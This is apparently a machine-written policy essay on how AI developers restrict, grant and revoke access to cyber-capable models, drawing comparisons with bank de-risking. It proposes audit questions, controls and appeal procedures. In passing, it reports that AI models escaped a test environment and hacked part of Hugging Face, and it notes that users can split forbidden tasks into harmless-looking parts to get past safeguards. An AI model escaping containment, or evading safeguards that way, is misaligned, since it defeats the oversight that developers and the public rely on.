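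De-risking is banks' term for dropping a whole group of customers instead of managing the risk each one poses. *Paying the price for sanctions* (Tadeo, 2014) reported that HSBC had closed the accounts of Syrian refugees and students in Britain, and of an Iranian on a student visa. Iranians also took three British banks to court in 2014, and two of the banks agreed to keep the accounts open until the court decided (Kamali Dehghan, 2014, *Iranians sue UK banks over closed accounts, claiming racial discrimination*).

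FATF (2014), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, criticized the "wholesale cutting loose of entire classes of customer". Its standards require banks to end a relationship only when they can't reduce the risk, judged case by case. It also warned that excluded people may turn to less regulated channels, where money is harder to trace. AI developers have a similar reason to worry that researchers they exclude will turn to models that nobody monitors.

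The guidance did not end the practice. In Euronews' *Italian banks are closing Iranian citizens' accounts over US sanctions* (2020), Hussein, a man in Milan, says his bank gave him two days' notice, although his salary went into the account and he had made no international transfers. Another customer, Nina, says staff told her the reason was her nationality. Italian banks are not allowed to refuse service for that reason, but Maryam, who had lived in Italy for 15 years, says many Iranians did not complain because they feared trouble with their residence permits.

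Banks have a financial reason to ignore the guidance. Thomson Reuters reports that the US Treasury found profitability to be the main factor in their decisions, because checking some customers properly is expensive. An AI developer faces the same temptation with applicants whose records are in a language its reviewers can't read. The developer may have a legitimate interest in saving money on reviewers, but it should not present that as a finding that those applicants are dangerous.

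The harm also reaches people who were never the bank's customers. Just Security's *Treasury is taking a more proactive approach to bank de-risking* describes how US banks closed the accounts of companies that Somali-Americans used to send their families money for food and shelter. In *Broken Relationships*, Kirschenmann, Borchert and colleagues studied firms in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost the services of larger foreign banks. The firms' exports fell, and higher sales at home only partly made up for the loss. Revenue and employment also fell, and some firms closed.

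Bank of America's policy is milder than a ban, because Iranian citizens can keep their accounts if they prove where they live. The appeals court noted that the bank had served 67,000 of them since 2016 and that Nia could point to only a handful of complaints. *Bank of America Wins Dismissal of Iranian Discrimination Claims* (Bloomberg News, 2024) reports that his suit alleged that the bank restricted or closed the accounts of as many as 15,000 Iranian Americans, which is more than a fifth of the 67,000 if both figures describe the same group. Neither figure shows how many closures were mistakes, and complaints are a poor measure if people are afraid to make them.

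FATF changed its standards again in February 2025 to put more weight on proportionate checks (FATF, 2025). CGAP's *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance* welcomes the change but points out that banks may still react too cautiously to FATF's mandatory rules. Someone has to check how banks and AI developers use their discretion.

### Questions for an auditor

An auditor should start by comparing approval rates among equally qualified applicants. Overall rates can mislead, as these invented figures show:

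| Approved | Strong record | Weak record | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 320 of 400 (80%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| Country B | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

Reviewers treat equally strong applicants alike here, and the whole gap comes from the difference in records. The auditor should then ask what counts as a strong record. If talks at American conferences count heavily, the program may be measuring who can get a visa.

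Several other questions are worth asking:

- **Do reviewers reach the same decision if only the country changes?** With the developer's permission, the auditor can submit pairs of test applications that are otherwise identical.
- **How many legitimate applicants from each country does the program refuse?** New reviewers can examine a random sample of refusals with the country hidden, including refusals that nobody appealed.
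- **Do approved users from one country misuse the tool less often than others?** The economist Gary Becker suggested a test of this kind for lenders. A lower rate may mean that reviewers demanded more from that country's applicants. But the rates can differ even under one standard, if one country has more applicants far above it, and misuse may be too rare to compare.
- **Where do applicants give up?** The auditor should compare failed ID checks, waiting times and costs by country, since people who abandon the process never appear among the refusals.
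- **Who never applied?** Researchers who see that their country is not on the list won't bother. Public credits for reported flaws give a rough idea of how many qualified people a country has.

A developer can't expect to do equally well on every measure of fairness. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that if two groups differ in their true rate of misuse, an imperfect risk score can't meet three conditions at once: it is calibrated for both groups, legitimate members of each group get the same average score, and malicious members of each group get the same average score. The auditor should therefore ask which measure the developer chose and why. For a legitimate applicant, the most important measure is how often the program refuses legitimate applicants from her country compared with those from elsewhere.

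## Choosing controls that replace or narrow a country rule

A developer that starts accepting legitimate applicants from a restricted country still has to address the danger that led to the restriction. OpenAI and Anthropic already require identity checks and security measures from all approved users, whatever their country, so a country rule helps only to the extent that it adds protection beyond those requirements.

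The table lists the main conditions published by OpenAI and in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. A phishing-resistant login is one that a fake website can't capture. Single sign-on makes staff use one login that their organization controls.

| Access level | Who can apply | Login and devices | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Adults with a paid plan | Two secure login methods, one of them a physical key | Authorized work on the applicant's own account |
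| Daybreak Red | Organizations | Single sign-on | Internal work by approved users and projects |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organizations with separate approval | Single sign-on | As for Red; by default, API requests only from approved network addresses |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Multi-factor login, phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | No default limit on users in an organization |
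| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations | Phishing-resistant login, organization-controlled devices | Up to 75 users, with background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection | Up to 25 users, with background checks |

### Identity checks

An identity check ties each account to a real person, so it helps against distillation through thousands of fake accounts. It also makes it harder for someone who has lost access to return under a new email address. But a hostile state can give its agents real passports, and knowing an honest applicant's name doesn't limit a government's power over her employer.

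Identity checks take most applicants some time and require them to give up some privacy. Individuals applying to Anthropic need a physical ID document, not a photocopy, and may have to take a live selfie. The burden is much greater for people whose documents the system handles badly. OpenAI says API verification can fail because a document doesn't match the account. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a developer says this happened because their Taiwanese ID was in Chinese and their account was in English, and that they then couldn't try again with a passport. In the thread that Alenezi started about OpenAI's cybersecurity program, an applicant in South Korea describes many failed attempts to photograph a national ID card. The applicant later got an electronic passport but could no longer start a check.

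These two people's own accounts show how an identity check can turn into a country rule that nobody decided on, but not how common such failures are. A developer can reduce the risk by accepting a second document and having a person look at names written in different scripts. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals for Daybreak verification, but by late November the process could include another attempt.

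### Proof of professional role

A passport doesn't show whether its holder works in security. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organization's cybersecurity capabilities and the defensive work they plan to do. Anthropic is more specific about what counts as proof. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can offer a recent credit in the CVE catalogue (the public list of known vulnerabilities) or full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams). Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

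Such evidence is harder for a hostile state to fake than a passport, but it won't screen out a real professional who works for that state. The student in the Changsha group who had interned at a security company could have described that internship truthfully.

Requiring proof of role is hardest on newcomers, who may be skilled but have little track record. Anthropic offers smaller testing firms another way to qualify. They need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. A young firm in Nairobi could meet all of these requirements without a well-known client.

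Some of the other proofs on Anthropic's list come from national schemes, such as FedRAMP in the US and CHECK in the UK. They are harmless as options, but a program that required one of them would be selecting by country.

### An accountable employer or sponsor

An organization that might lose its own access has a reason to supervise its staff. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams, which test their own organization's systems by attacking them, to name the team and its lead. It also asks them to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The organization can later add only people from that team, and the developer has a named contact if something goes wrong.

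A developer that can't read an applicant's identity card can also verify the applicant's employer instead. This saves reviewers time, since one application covers a whole team. But it doesn't help if the danger is a government that can compel companies, because the government would give its order to the employer. A criminal group can also set up a front company, so a year-old registration is weak evidence unless the company also has clients or published work.

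Researchers who work alone lose the most. With few exceptions, individuals can't get Daybreak Red, and Anthropic limits them to Defense Access. A sponsor could help them qualify for higher access. Suppose a researcher in Hanoi has reported a dozen flaws to a Canadian software company. The company could vouch for her, agree to answer questions about her work, and accept that it may lose the right to sponsor anyone if she misuses the tool. The obvious risk is that sponsors will start selling their approval, so the developer should cap how many people each one can vouch for.

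### Hardware security keys

A physical security key holds a secret that nobody can copy off the device, so an attacker who steals a password still can't log in. OpenAI checks the key's model when someone registers it for Daybreak Blue. Passkeys stored on a phone or in a password manager don't qualify.

Security keys protect legitimate users' accounts from misuse. They make it harder for proxy services to resell one login to hundreds of customers, and for a foreign intelligence service to get in with a stolen password. A country rule does little about either problem, because the account belongs to someone in an approved country. But a developer can't infer a user's intentions from a key, and a willing accomplice can still log in and hand the laptop to someone else.

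API keys are another weakness, because programs use them without anyone logging in. Anthropic now limits Defense Access users to API keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December it will allow them no API keys.

For applicants, the price of the device may matter less than the risk of being locked out. Someone who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account for good, and support staff can't bypass the protection. Employer-managed accounts can't use the security setting that individual Daybreak access requires. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user says OpenAI's support staff suggested switching from a work address to a personal one for this reason. The user passed Persona's check on the new account but still got a message that the identity couldn't be verified or the account was ineligible.

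Even people who qualify need time to comply. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, set a deadline of 1 September for individual users, which OpenAI later moved to 1 October. A replacement key may take weeks to reach some countries, so a short deadline can shut out users there even if the rule doesn't mention their country.

### Limits on networks and projects

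Administrators turn on Daybreak only for particular users or API projects, and OpenAI won't accept an API key from another project. GPT-6 Cyber also has a list of approved addresses, so a thief who copies the right key still has to send requests from the organization's network.

These limits address the concern that access will leak from an approved organization to a subsidiary, contractor or customer elsewhere. A developer that trusts an American bank's security team but not its whole foreign supply chain can approve the team and exclude everyone else, wherever they are. The limits don't help if a member of the team is dishonest or an intruder is already inside the bank's network. They also don't control the results, which anyone with access can email to someone else.

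Large organizations can manage this fairly easily. A small firm whose network address keeps changing may need to pay for a fixed one. Mistakes are also easier to make. On Anthropic's API console, every administrator counts towards the user limit, and an organization that exceeds the limit loses access in all its workspaces until it complies. A firm with 70 testers and six administrators would exceed the Red Team Access limit of 75, and its whole team would have to stop work.

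### Monitoring of use

The controls discussed so far mostly depend on who applicants are and how they connect. Monitoring covers what they do with the model, so it offers the best chance of catching a state's agent who has passed every check. It can also detect distillation.

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when a user asks for high-risk behaviour, and that OpenAI has added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. Rule-breaking by models is a real concern because OpenAI models escaped a test environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked into part of Hugging Face, and a model can do that whatever its user's nationality.

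Monitoring usually requires the developer to keep records of what users ask. Anthropic requires everyone in its program to accept this, except organizations with an exemption. OpenAI lets some API customers have their data deleted instead, but generally requires those using GPT-6 Cyber to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing. Records of a security team's requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A European ministry might hesitate to leave such records with an American company because the US government can compel companies to cooperate, which is much the same reason Anthropic refuses companies under Chinese control.

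Users also worry about how else a developer will use their records. In the autumn OpenAI told people who had Daybreak Blue on personal accounts that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Some feared that they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that OpenAI would use the data to prevent abuse. A developer should settle how it will use the records before it collects any, since a researcher who doesn't trust it on this may move to an open-weight model.

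Monitoring may catch misuse too late, because an attacker needs only one working exploit. It can also interrupt honest work. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that OpenAI warned GPT-6 Astra's safeguards may stop even tasks unrelated to security. Monitoring also doesn't cover what happens away from the developer's servers. If a company finds 50 flaws through proper requests and its government then demands the list, the developer will see nothing wrong in its records.

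### A less permissive tier

If some danger remains after all this, the developer can offer less instead of nothing. How much that holds back depends on the tier. OpenAI tested how often its models complete requests for advanced techniques such as chaining exploits together or bypassing logins:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
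| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue users got almost no extra help with these requests, although Blue removes blocks on more ordinary work such as incident response. A developer that fears agents who want to write exploits could close Red to applicants from a country and leave Blue open. The figures measure only how often the model agrees to help in a test that OpenAI designed. They don't show how much harm a determined user could do with Blue, for example by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless.

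A lower tier still hinders defenders who need to prove that a flaw is exploitable. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work. A developer may also stop considering applicants of certain nationalities for anything above the lower tier. If an applicant for a higher tier already qualifies for a lower one, Anthropic sensibly grants the lower tier while it reviews the rest of the application.

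A developer can also provide results without giving access to the model. Anthropic allows approved firms to apply to run a managed service, in which the firm's staff use Claude on a customer's systems and the customer receives only finished work, such as a report or repaired code. A hospital in a country where the developer can't vet anyone could get its software checked this way, if the developer's regional terms allowed it. The hospital would have to trust the firm with its code. This arrangement wouldn't satisfy a developer worried that governments will force companies to hand over what they know, because the customer still receives a list of flaws.

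### Access for partner countries

Partner-country access falls between opening a program to everyone and closing it to foreigners. The developer admits organizations from chosen countries, often with help from their governments. OpenAI was already dealing with allied governments in the spring of 2026. UNN's *OpenAI presented a new AI-based cyber tool to the US government*, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI held closed briefings on GPT-5.4-Cyber for US federal agencies, state governments and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

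On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. The program would start in the United States and expand to partner countries "in the coming weeks". Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. If recipients use the credits on that schedule, little may be left for countries that join late.

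On 23 September OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help defend civilian infrastructure, working with the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. *'Ukraine is already on the front line'* (Stan, 2026) cites a BBC report that access is free and includes GPT-5.6 Sol. The need is clear, since Ukraine's incident-response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and the energy sector.

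According to Stan, OpenAI also said that defenders in France, Germany, Poland and other European countries were already using its cyber models. ENISA, the EU agency that did not get access to Mythos in June, used the models to find flaws in software that EU institutions rely on, and OpenAI says all of them have since been fixed. European organizations therefore have access, but their countries have not necessarily joined the subsidy.

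#### What governments can and can't vouch for

A partner government knows who runs the power grid and can confirm that an applicant works there, information a developer would struggle to get by itself. It can also investigate if someone misuses the tool. Partner access is therefore a good option in countries where identity checks don't work, and it saves the developer's reviewers time.

A government agreement is much less useful to an independent researcher. The agreement with Ukraine's government doesn't give a freelance bug hunter in Lviv an account, and she may have no official to vouch for her. Governments are likely to put forward their own agencies and large companies first. A small firm that maintains widely used software might be a better choice, but it may have no contacts in the ministry.

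Partner lists reflect alliances as well as risk. Ukraine came second in the World Cybercrime Index, so a developer that chose countries by that ranking would have excluded it. Admitting its government teams was still reasonable, because the index does not assess the people who defend Ukrainian hospitals. The same reasoning would apply to hospital defenders in a country without close ties to Washington, but they may wait much longer for an offer.

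The developer may also have its own reasons for choosing a partner. Commenting on OpenAI's offer to Ukraine, Jamie MacColl of RUSI said that large technology companies have long supported the country partly out of altruism and partly for the valuable data and intelligence they get in return, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's account of a BBC report. Such mixed motives are a poor guide to which country needs help next, even if they don't make the help less useful to Ukraine.

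#### Country as one factor in a review

Anthropic has said it chose foreign partners for Glasswing because their software is important. The US government has more say over Specialized Access, the tier that Glasswing members are moving into. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company reviews every applicant for this tier in depth with the US government. Anthropic says it is also working with the government to make more organizations eligible, in the United States and abroad. A French power company that wants Specialized Access must therefore pass a review that involves a foreign government, even though no published list excludes France.

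According to the same page, Anthropic considers an organization's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert its access or compel it to give that access up. These criteria improve on a list of countries because they name the ways in which a country might matter, so a reviewer can check whether each applies to a particular applicant. But unlike with a list, an applicant who is refused can't tell whether the country was the reason.

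Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations in any country that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An organization's customers are a much better guide to the risk of state misuse than its nationality, but this criterion also excludes some legitimate defenders. OpenAI, by contrast, counts defence and law enforcement organizations among Daybreak's users.

A developer that wants partner countries should publish the requirements for becoming one. It should also keep an ordinary application route open for people whose governments haven't met those requirements or haven't nominated them.

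### A procedure for deciding on a country rule

The following procedure allows a country rule only if a named reason for it survives every narrower control.

1. **Separate out what the law requires.** Apply a legal restriction to the people it covers and for as long as it lasts. The remaining steps are for restrictions that the developer chooses.
2. **Name the danger and the tier.** "Security" is too vague. "The government of X could order a company to hand over unpatched flaws that it found with our strongest model" is specific enough for someone to dispute.
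3. **Go through the controls in order,** from identity checks to a less permissive tier, and write down what each one leaves unsolved. Consider them together, because a hardware key is worth more once the developer knows who owns it. If the remaining danger is acceptable, stop here and have no country rule.
4. **Try partner access or a managed service** for applicants whom the developer can't vet itself.
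5. **Narrow whatever rule is left.** Use the measure of region that fits the danger, apply it only to the tier that creates the danger, and check that the harm it prevents is greater than the harm to the defenders it excludes.
6. **Say what would earn an exception.** If no evidence could, explain why.
7. **Give the rule an owner and a review date.** The owner is a named person who has to defend it. If nobody renews the rule with fresh evidence by the review date, it ends.

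Here is where the six reasons for a regional limit usually come out:

| Reason | What the narrower controls achieve | Country rule that may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile state actors | Stop many agents; a well-prepared one may pass | Perhaps one for the strongest tier, with exceptions for people with independent evidence |
| Companies that a government can compel | Little, because the misuse happens after the approved work | An ownership and control rule for tiers that can find serious flaws |
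| Distillation | Make mass copying expensive and easier to detect | None for a vetted program |
| Identity checks that do not work | Replace the document with another one, a business check or a sponsor | None, unless every substitute fails |
| Local regulation | Nothing, because the law still applies | A location or residence rule that matches the law |
| Limited staff or capacity | Put the applicants who would protect the most people first | None, except a short delay for a specific shortage |

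For compelled companies, the finished rule might read: "Until 1 June 2027, companies that the government of X can order to disclose vulnerabilities may not use our exploit-writing models. They may apply for the lower tier. The head of the access program owns this rule and will end it early if an equally capable open-weight model appears." The rule does not cover citizens of X who work elsewhere, and a company that thinks it is exempt knows it has to prove that the government cannot order it to disclose vulnerabilities. Letting compelled companies into the lower tier makes sense only if they could find most of the same flaws with other tools. The owner should check whether this is still true at each review, because the lower tier will get stronger models too.

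## Revoking access: notice, reasons and appeal

Revocation is the withdrawal of access that a developer has already granted. It can follow a change to a country rule, a lapsed subscription, suspected misuse or a mistake by the developer. Some Daybreak Blue users lost access in August 2026, which OpenAI attributed to its own mistake.

### The Daybreak removals of August 2026

Around 19 August, people with approved access to Daybreak Blue opened OpenAI's cybersecurity page and were invited to start verification, as if they had never applied. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reports passing verification on 11 August and losing access on the 19th. Another reports having access for only one day. Several say they received no email or warning. These are self-reports, and people whose problem is fixed seldom post on a support forum, so the thread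 can't show how many lost access or how many got it back.

OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users". It said it had emailed them and that they would have to verify again. By 20 August OpenAI had explained on its help page that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. "This was our error, and we're sorry for the disruption," it wrote. People who had received the email could reapply under the current requirements, but approval was not guaranteed.

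It is unclear from this explanation whether the fault deleted valid approvals, or whether the verification process had approved people without checking them properly and OpenAI removed those approvals when it repaired the fault. The help page fits the second possibility slightly better, because it describes the removals as part of the correction. OpenAI should simply restore any approval it deleted by accident, but it has a good reason to check people again if it never checked them properly.

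Reapplying did not work for everyone. Some users in the thread say the link in OpenAI's email led to an error, and one says the page wouldn't let them start again after three rejections. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, the user who had held Blue for more than a month says support staff confirmed the technical issue and told them to reapply, but the new check found them ineligible. According to the user, support could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result, which it called a "definitive eligibility result".

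Another person, whose first application failed, asked for much less. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* describes how they recorded the data passing between their browser and OpenAI. The data listed their account as eligible before Persona's identity check and the check as failed afterwards. They accepted that Persona might really have rejected them, and wanted OpenAI only to confirm that its record matched Persona's. They say support kept replying that it could not offer an appeal, which they had not requested.

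Some of the failed checks that summer were unrelated to the August removals. One user in *Trusted Access cyber verification error* reports that, since mid-July, verification had failed before users could submit a document. *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* (2026) begins with a user who lost access on 7 July. OpenAI's email gave a specific reason, that the account no longer had an eligible paid plan, and explained how to regain access. The user says they bought a plan and then failed verification with the same documents as before.

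#### What changed on the help page

By mid-November OpenAI had revised the page in several ways:

| Subject | 20 August | Mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Trying again | Verification "does not support retries or appeals" | Possible if the verification process offers another attempt |
| Appeals | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
| Support staff | Cannot override or explain a result | The same |
| Revocation notices | No general advice | Users should read the notice to see which requirement changed |
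| Regions | Not mentioned | Daybreak "isn't available in every region" |

OpenAI's late November version had the same wording on retries and regions. Allowing some retries was an improvement, but OpenAI decides who gets one. OpenAI also deleted the sentence that ruled out appeals, but someone who fails again still has nobody to appeal to. The earlier policy had also confused people. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an OpenAI support agent told a user that the program allowed no retries, while the user said the application page kept prompting them to retry.

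### Whether the removals were regional

None of this shows that OpenAI removed people in August because of where they lived. OpenAI may have introduced its regional limit between August and November, or it may have described an older limit for the first time. Either way, OpenAI cites the limit to explain why Daybreak is unavailable to some accounts and does not connect it with the removals.

The forum threads don't help much, because few users mention their country. One user, a Russian citizen who was born in Estonia and has always lived there, could not get the verification system to accept photos of an Estonian residence card. But this user was applying for access, not trying to recover it, and the error message was about the photos.

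OpenAI could settle the question with four kinds of record:

- a description of the fault and of the change that corrected it, including any change to country settings
- the eligibility rules that applied when it first approved each user, on 19 August, and when the user reapplied, with the start date of any regional limit
- the country of every approved account, including those that kept access, and how OpenAI determined it
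- the recorded reason for each removal and each failed reapplication

Counts by country alone would not show why users were removed. If OpenAI removed 30% of approved users in one country and 2% elsewhere, the cause could be an unannounced country rule or a fault in reading that country's identity cards. The description of the fault and the recorded reasons would show which it was. If the removals were spread evenly across countries, a regional cause would be very unlikely.

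### Why revocation does more harm than refusal

Losing access can be more disruptive than being refused it, because a rejected applicant can carry on with the tools she already uses, while an existing user may be in the middle of a job that depends on the access. One user reported in August getting an error message even when trying to look at old chats in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI now tells users that losing Daybreak does not delete their chats, but a researcher who can't open them still has to stop work. When Anthropic shut down two models worldwide in June, the former cyber official Camille Stewart Gloster told Bloomberg Government that many companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt would cut this work short.

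When researchers lose access, flaws may go unreported. Suppose a researcher suspects a flaw in a router but loses access to the model before she can confirm it. She can report her suspicion to the manufacturer, which may ignore it, or she can move on. Either way, the flaw may remain until an attacker finds it.

The prospect of losing access can also change what researchers are willing to study. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) draws on informal discussions with people who test AI models for flaws. It reports that many researchers wait to see what happens to the first people who try something, and that some choose safer topics. The paper acknowledges that its sample is skewed, and it covers research on AI models, whereas Daybreak users mostly examine other software. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argues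 that AI companies discourage research on AI models by implicitly threatening bans. Ordinary customers can feel the same pressure. One forum user who failed Daybreak verification was auditing their own company's code, and now worries about losing their account if they ask ChatGPT about security.

Revocation also casts suspicion on the researcher. People outside the program may assume that a refused applicant lacked experience or that the program was full, but they are likely to think that someone who was removed did something wrong. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter for security jobs says OpenAI deactivated their account for "Cyber Abuse", and blames the résumés of security testers they had pasted into ChatGPT. Unlike the August users, the recruiter could appeal, but they got a form reply and doubted that a person had read the appeal. If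 their account is right, an accusation that could badly damage a career in security rested on a misunderstanding. People can feel accused even when they are given no reason. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* is an August 2025 complaint from a user who passed an identity check, was then refused without explanation, and asked why OpenAI was treating its customers like suspects.

Some August users may have found substitutes. Several people in the thread about the July removal say they moved to Claude after Anthropic's verification program approved them. Switching makes the loss smaller, but it depends on a second developer accepting the user.

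Revocation is in one respect more urgent than refusal, because an approved user already has the tool and can do harm today. But the developer also knows much more about an approved user than about an applicant, including how she has used the model. It should therefore act quickly when it sees signs of misuse in its records, and otherwise require stronger evidence to remove a user than to reject an applicant.

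### Standards for suspending accounts

Other industries have worked out much of what a fair procedure needs. *The Santa Clara Principles*, by a coalition that includes Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, cover online platforms that remove posts or suspend accounts. Under the principles, a platform should tell the user which specific rule they broke, and send the notice in a form they can still read after losing the account. Someone who took no part in the first decision should hear the appeal, consider new evidence and explain the result. The platform should also tell the user if a government was involved. Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, have endorsed the principles since 2018.

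The EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in part in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, contains similar duties. Article 17 requires hosting services to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend an account over its content. Article 20 gives users of online platforms at least six months to complain. The Act was written for services that host users' posts, so it is only a useful comparison for an AI access program.

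Britain's new rules for banks and payment firms are a closer comparison, because they deal with losing a service. For open-ended contracts made since 28 April 2026, a firm must normally give 90 days' notice and explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, according to DLA Piper (2025). The notice period used to be two months, and the longer one gives customers time to challenge the decision or find another provider, according to Linklaters' *New rules to protect against de-banking*.

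AI developers have been slower to make such commitments. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that 8 of 14 developers disclosed whether users could appeal against enforcement, and 7 disclosed whether they gave reasons. Those 7 may include developers that gave no reasons, because the scoring rules of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) also awarded the point to developers that disclosed this.

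Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise a transparent appeal, ideally with independent review, and to reinstate researchers they have wrongly penalized. They also suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. HackerOne (2026), which runs programs for reporting security flaws, has since introduced a narrower commitment. Companies that adopt it agree not to sue people who test their AI systems in good faith and to exempt them from some terms of service. The announcement does not mention appeals or keeping accounts open. The commitment also covers only the company's own AI systems, so a Daybreak user examining a router would need some other protection.

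### A procedure for revoking access

A developer can adapt these standards to an access program in six steps.

1. **Give advance notice unless there is danger.** For a regional change, 90 days is a reasonable default. It matches the British payment rules, and Longpre and colleagues note that researchers usually keep a reported flaw confidential for about the same time, so someone who has just reported one could see it through to the repair. A dishonest user gets the same 90 days, however, so the developer should keep monitoring and shorten the period if it is responding to a specific threat.
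2. **Give a specific reason.** Name the requirement and the fact that fails it, such as an expired document. Say whether a law, a government request or the developer's own policy is behind the decision.
3. **Let a person review it.** The reviewer should have had no part in the decision, be able to see the whole file, and have the power to reverse the result.
4. **Set deadlines for both sides.** The user might have six months to appeal and the developer 14 days to answer. If the developer misses its deadline, the user should get the old access back until it decides, unless there are signs of danger.
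5. **Offer a lower tier in the meantime.** A Red user could drop to Blue, and a Blue user to standard safeguards, with which OpenAI still expects people to do secure code review and patching.
6. **Keep a record by country.** Count approved users, revocations, appeals and reversals, and how long each appeal took.

OpenAI has already used something like the fifth step. In early 2026, it sent suspicious requests to a less capable model and was adding messages to tell users when this happened, according to its *Cyber Safety*. It also planned to judge single requests instead of whole accounts in most cases, which would reduce the harm one odd request does to an honest user. In *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI describes temporary limits on API access while it reviews suspicious activity, and acknowledges that legitimate research may sometimes trigger them.

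The record by country has to include the number of approved users, because counts of revocations, like counts of bans, mean little without a total to compare them with. If most appeals from one country succeed, the check is probably failing there. The Santa Clara Principles call for figures on suspensions and appeals by country, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) asks developers to disclose usage by geography. Figures for small countries may need to be combined so that nobody can identify the users.

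The right notice and interim access depend on the cause:

| Cause | When access should end | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of misuse | At once, with notice the same day | Standard safeguards, or none if the danger is serious |
| Stolen login | At once | None until the owner regains control, then full access |
| Lapsed plan or missing security key | After two weeks' warning | One tier lower if the account is insecure, otherwise unchanged |
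| The developer's own error | Only if the user fails a new check | Unchanged, unless there are signs of misuse |
| Regional change | After 90 days | Unchanged |
| Legal order | When the order requires | Whatever the order allows |

#### How the August removals compare

OpenAI did some of this. It admitted the fault, apologized, wrote to the people affected and told everyone else that the fault didn't require them to verify again. But users say they lost access before OpenAI told them anything. OpenAI explained the removals but not the later findings of ineligibility, and support staff couldn't correct mistakes. The help page gave no deadline for deciding new applications and no figures by country. The removed users could still use ChatGPT with standard safeguards, as any customer could.

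OpenAI could probably have left these users in Blue for two weeks while it checked them again, because Blue users got almost no extra help with advanced attack techniques in OpenAI's own test. If the fault had let in people who had never passed a check, OpenAI could have suspended those accounts first, along with any that showed signs of misuse. It could also have compared its records with Persona's for everyone who failed afterwards, and corrected any mismatch without requiring an appeal.

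### Whether detailed reasons help abusers

Developers have good reason to be careful about explanations. If OpenAI told a fraudster that it had rejected a passport because of the typeface, the next forgery would have the right typeface. Unlimited retries would also help him, because each attempt would teach him something about which documents get through. A limit on retries is sensible, provided an honest person who reaches it can ask a human to review the case.

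This objection applies to how a developer detects a violation much more than to the rule the user broke. "We believe you shared your access with people outside your organization" reveals little about detection. Adding that the developer noticed because two laptops used the same account from different cities would tell the user what to avoid next time. For most of the causes in the table, the developer has nothing to hide. A user can find out whether her plan has lapsed, a regional rule should be public anyway, and an attacker learns nothing useful from hearing that the developer made a mistake.

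The hardest case is a suspected agent of a hostile state, who might learn from a detailed reason how the developer found him. The developer can name the general rule, say that it is withholding details, and show the whole file to the reviewer. Existing standards allow for this. Linklaters notes that the British payment rules have exceptions to let firms comply with financial crime law, and the Santa Clara Principles allow exceptions to notice for cases such as phishing and malware if the company publishes them in advance. An AI developer should also define its exception narrowly, because almost any decision in a cybersecurity program can be called a security matter, and a broad exception would soon cover nearly every revocation.

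Withholding reasons also weakens security. People who don't know why they failed will try again with another device, browser or account setting. One forum user in August turned on stronger login protection and reapplied, and another says a colleague passed after several tries on different devices. To the developer, these retries may look like an attacker testing the system, which makes real attackers harder to identify.

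### A model notice for a regional change

The following notice is for an invented program that can no longer check one country's identity documents. It goes out on 1 March 2027.

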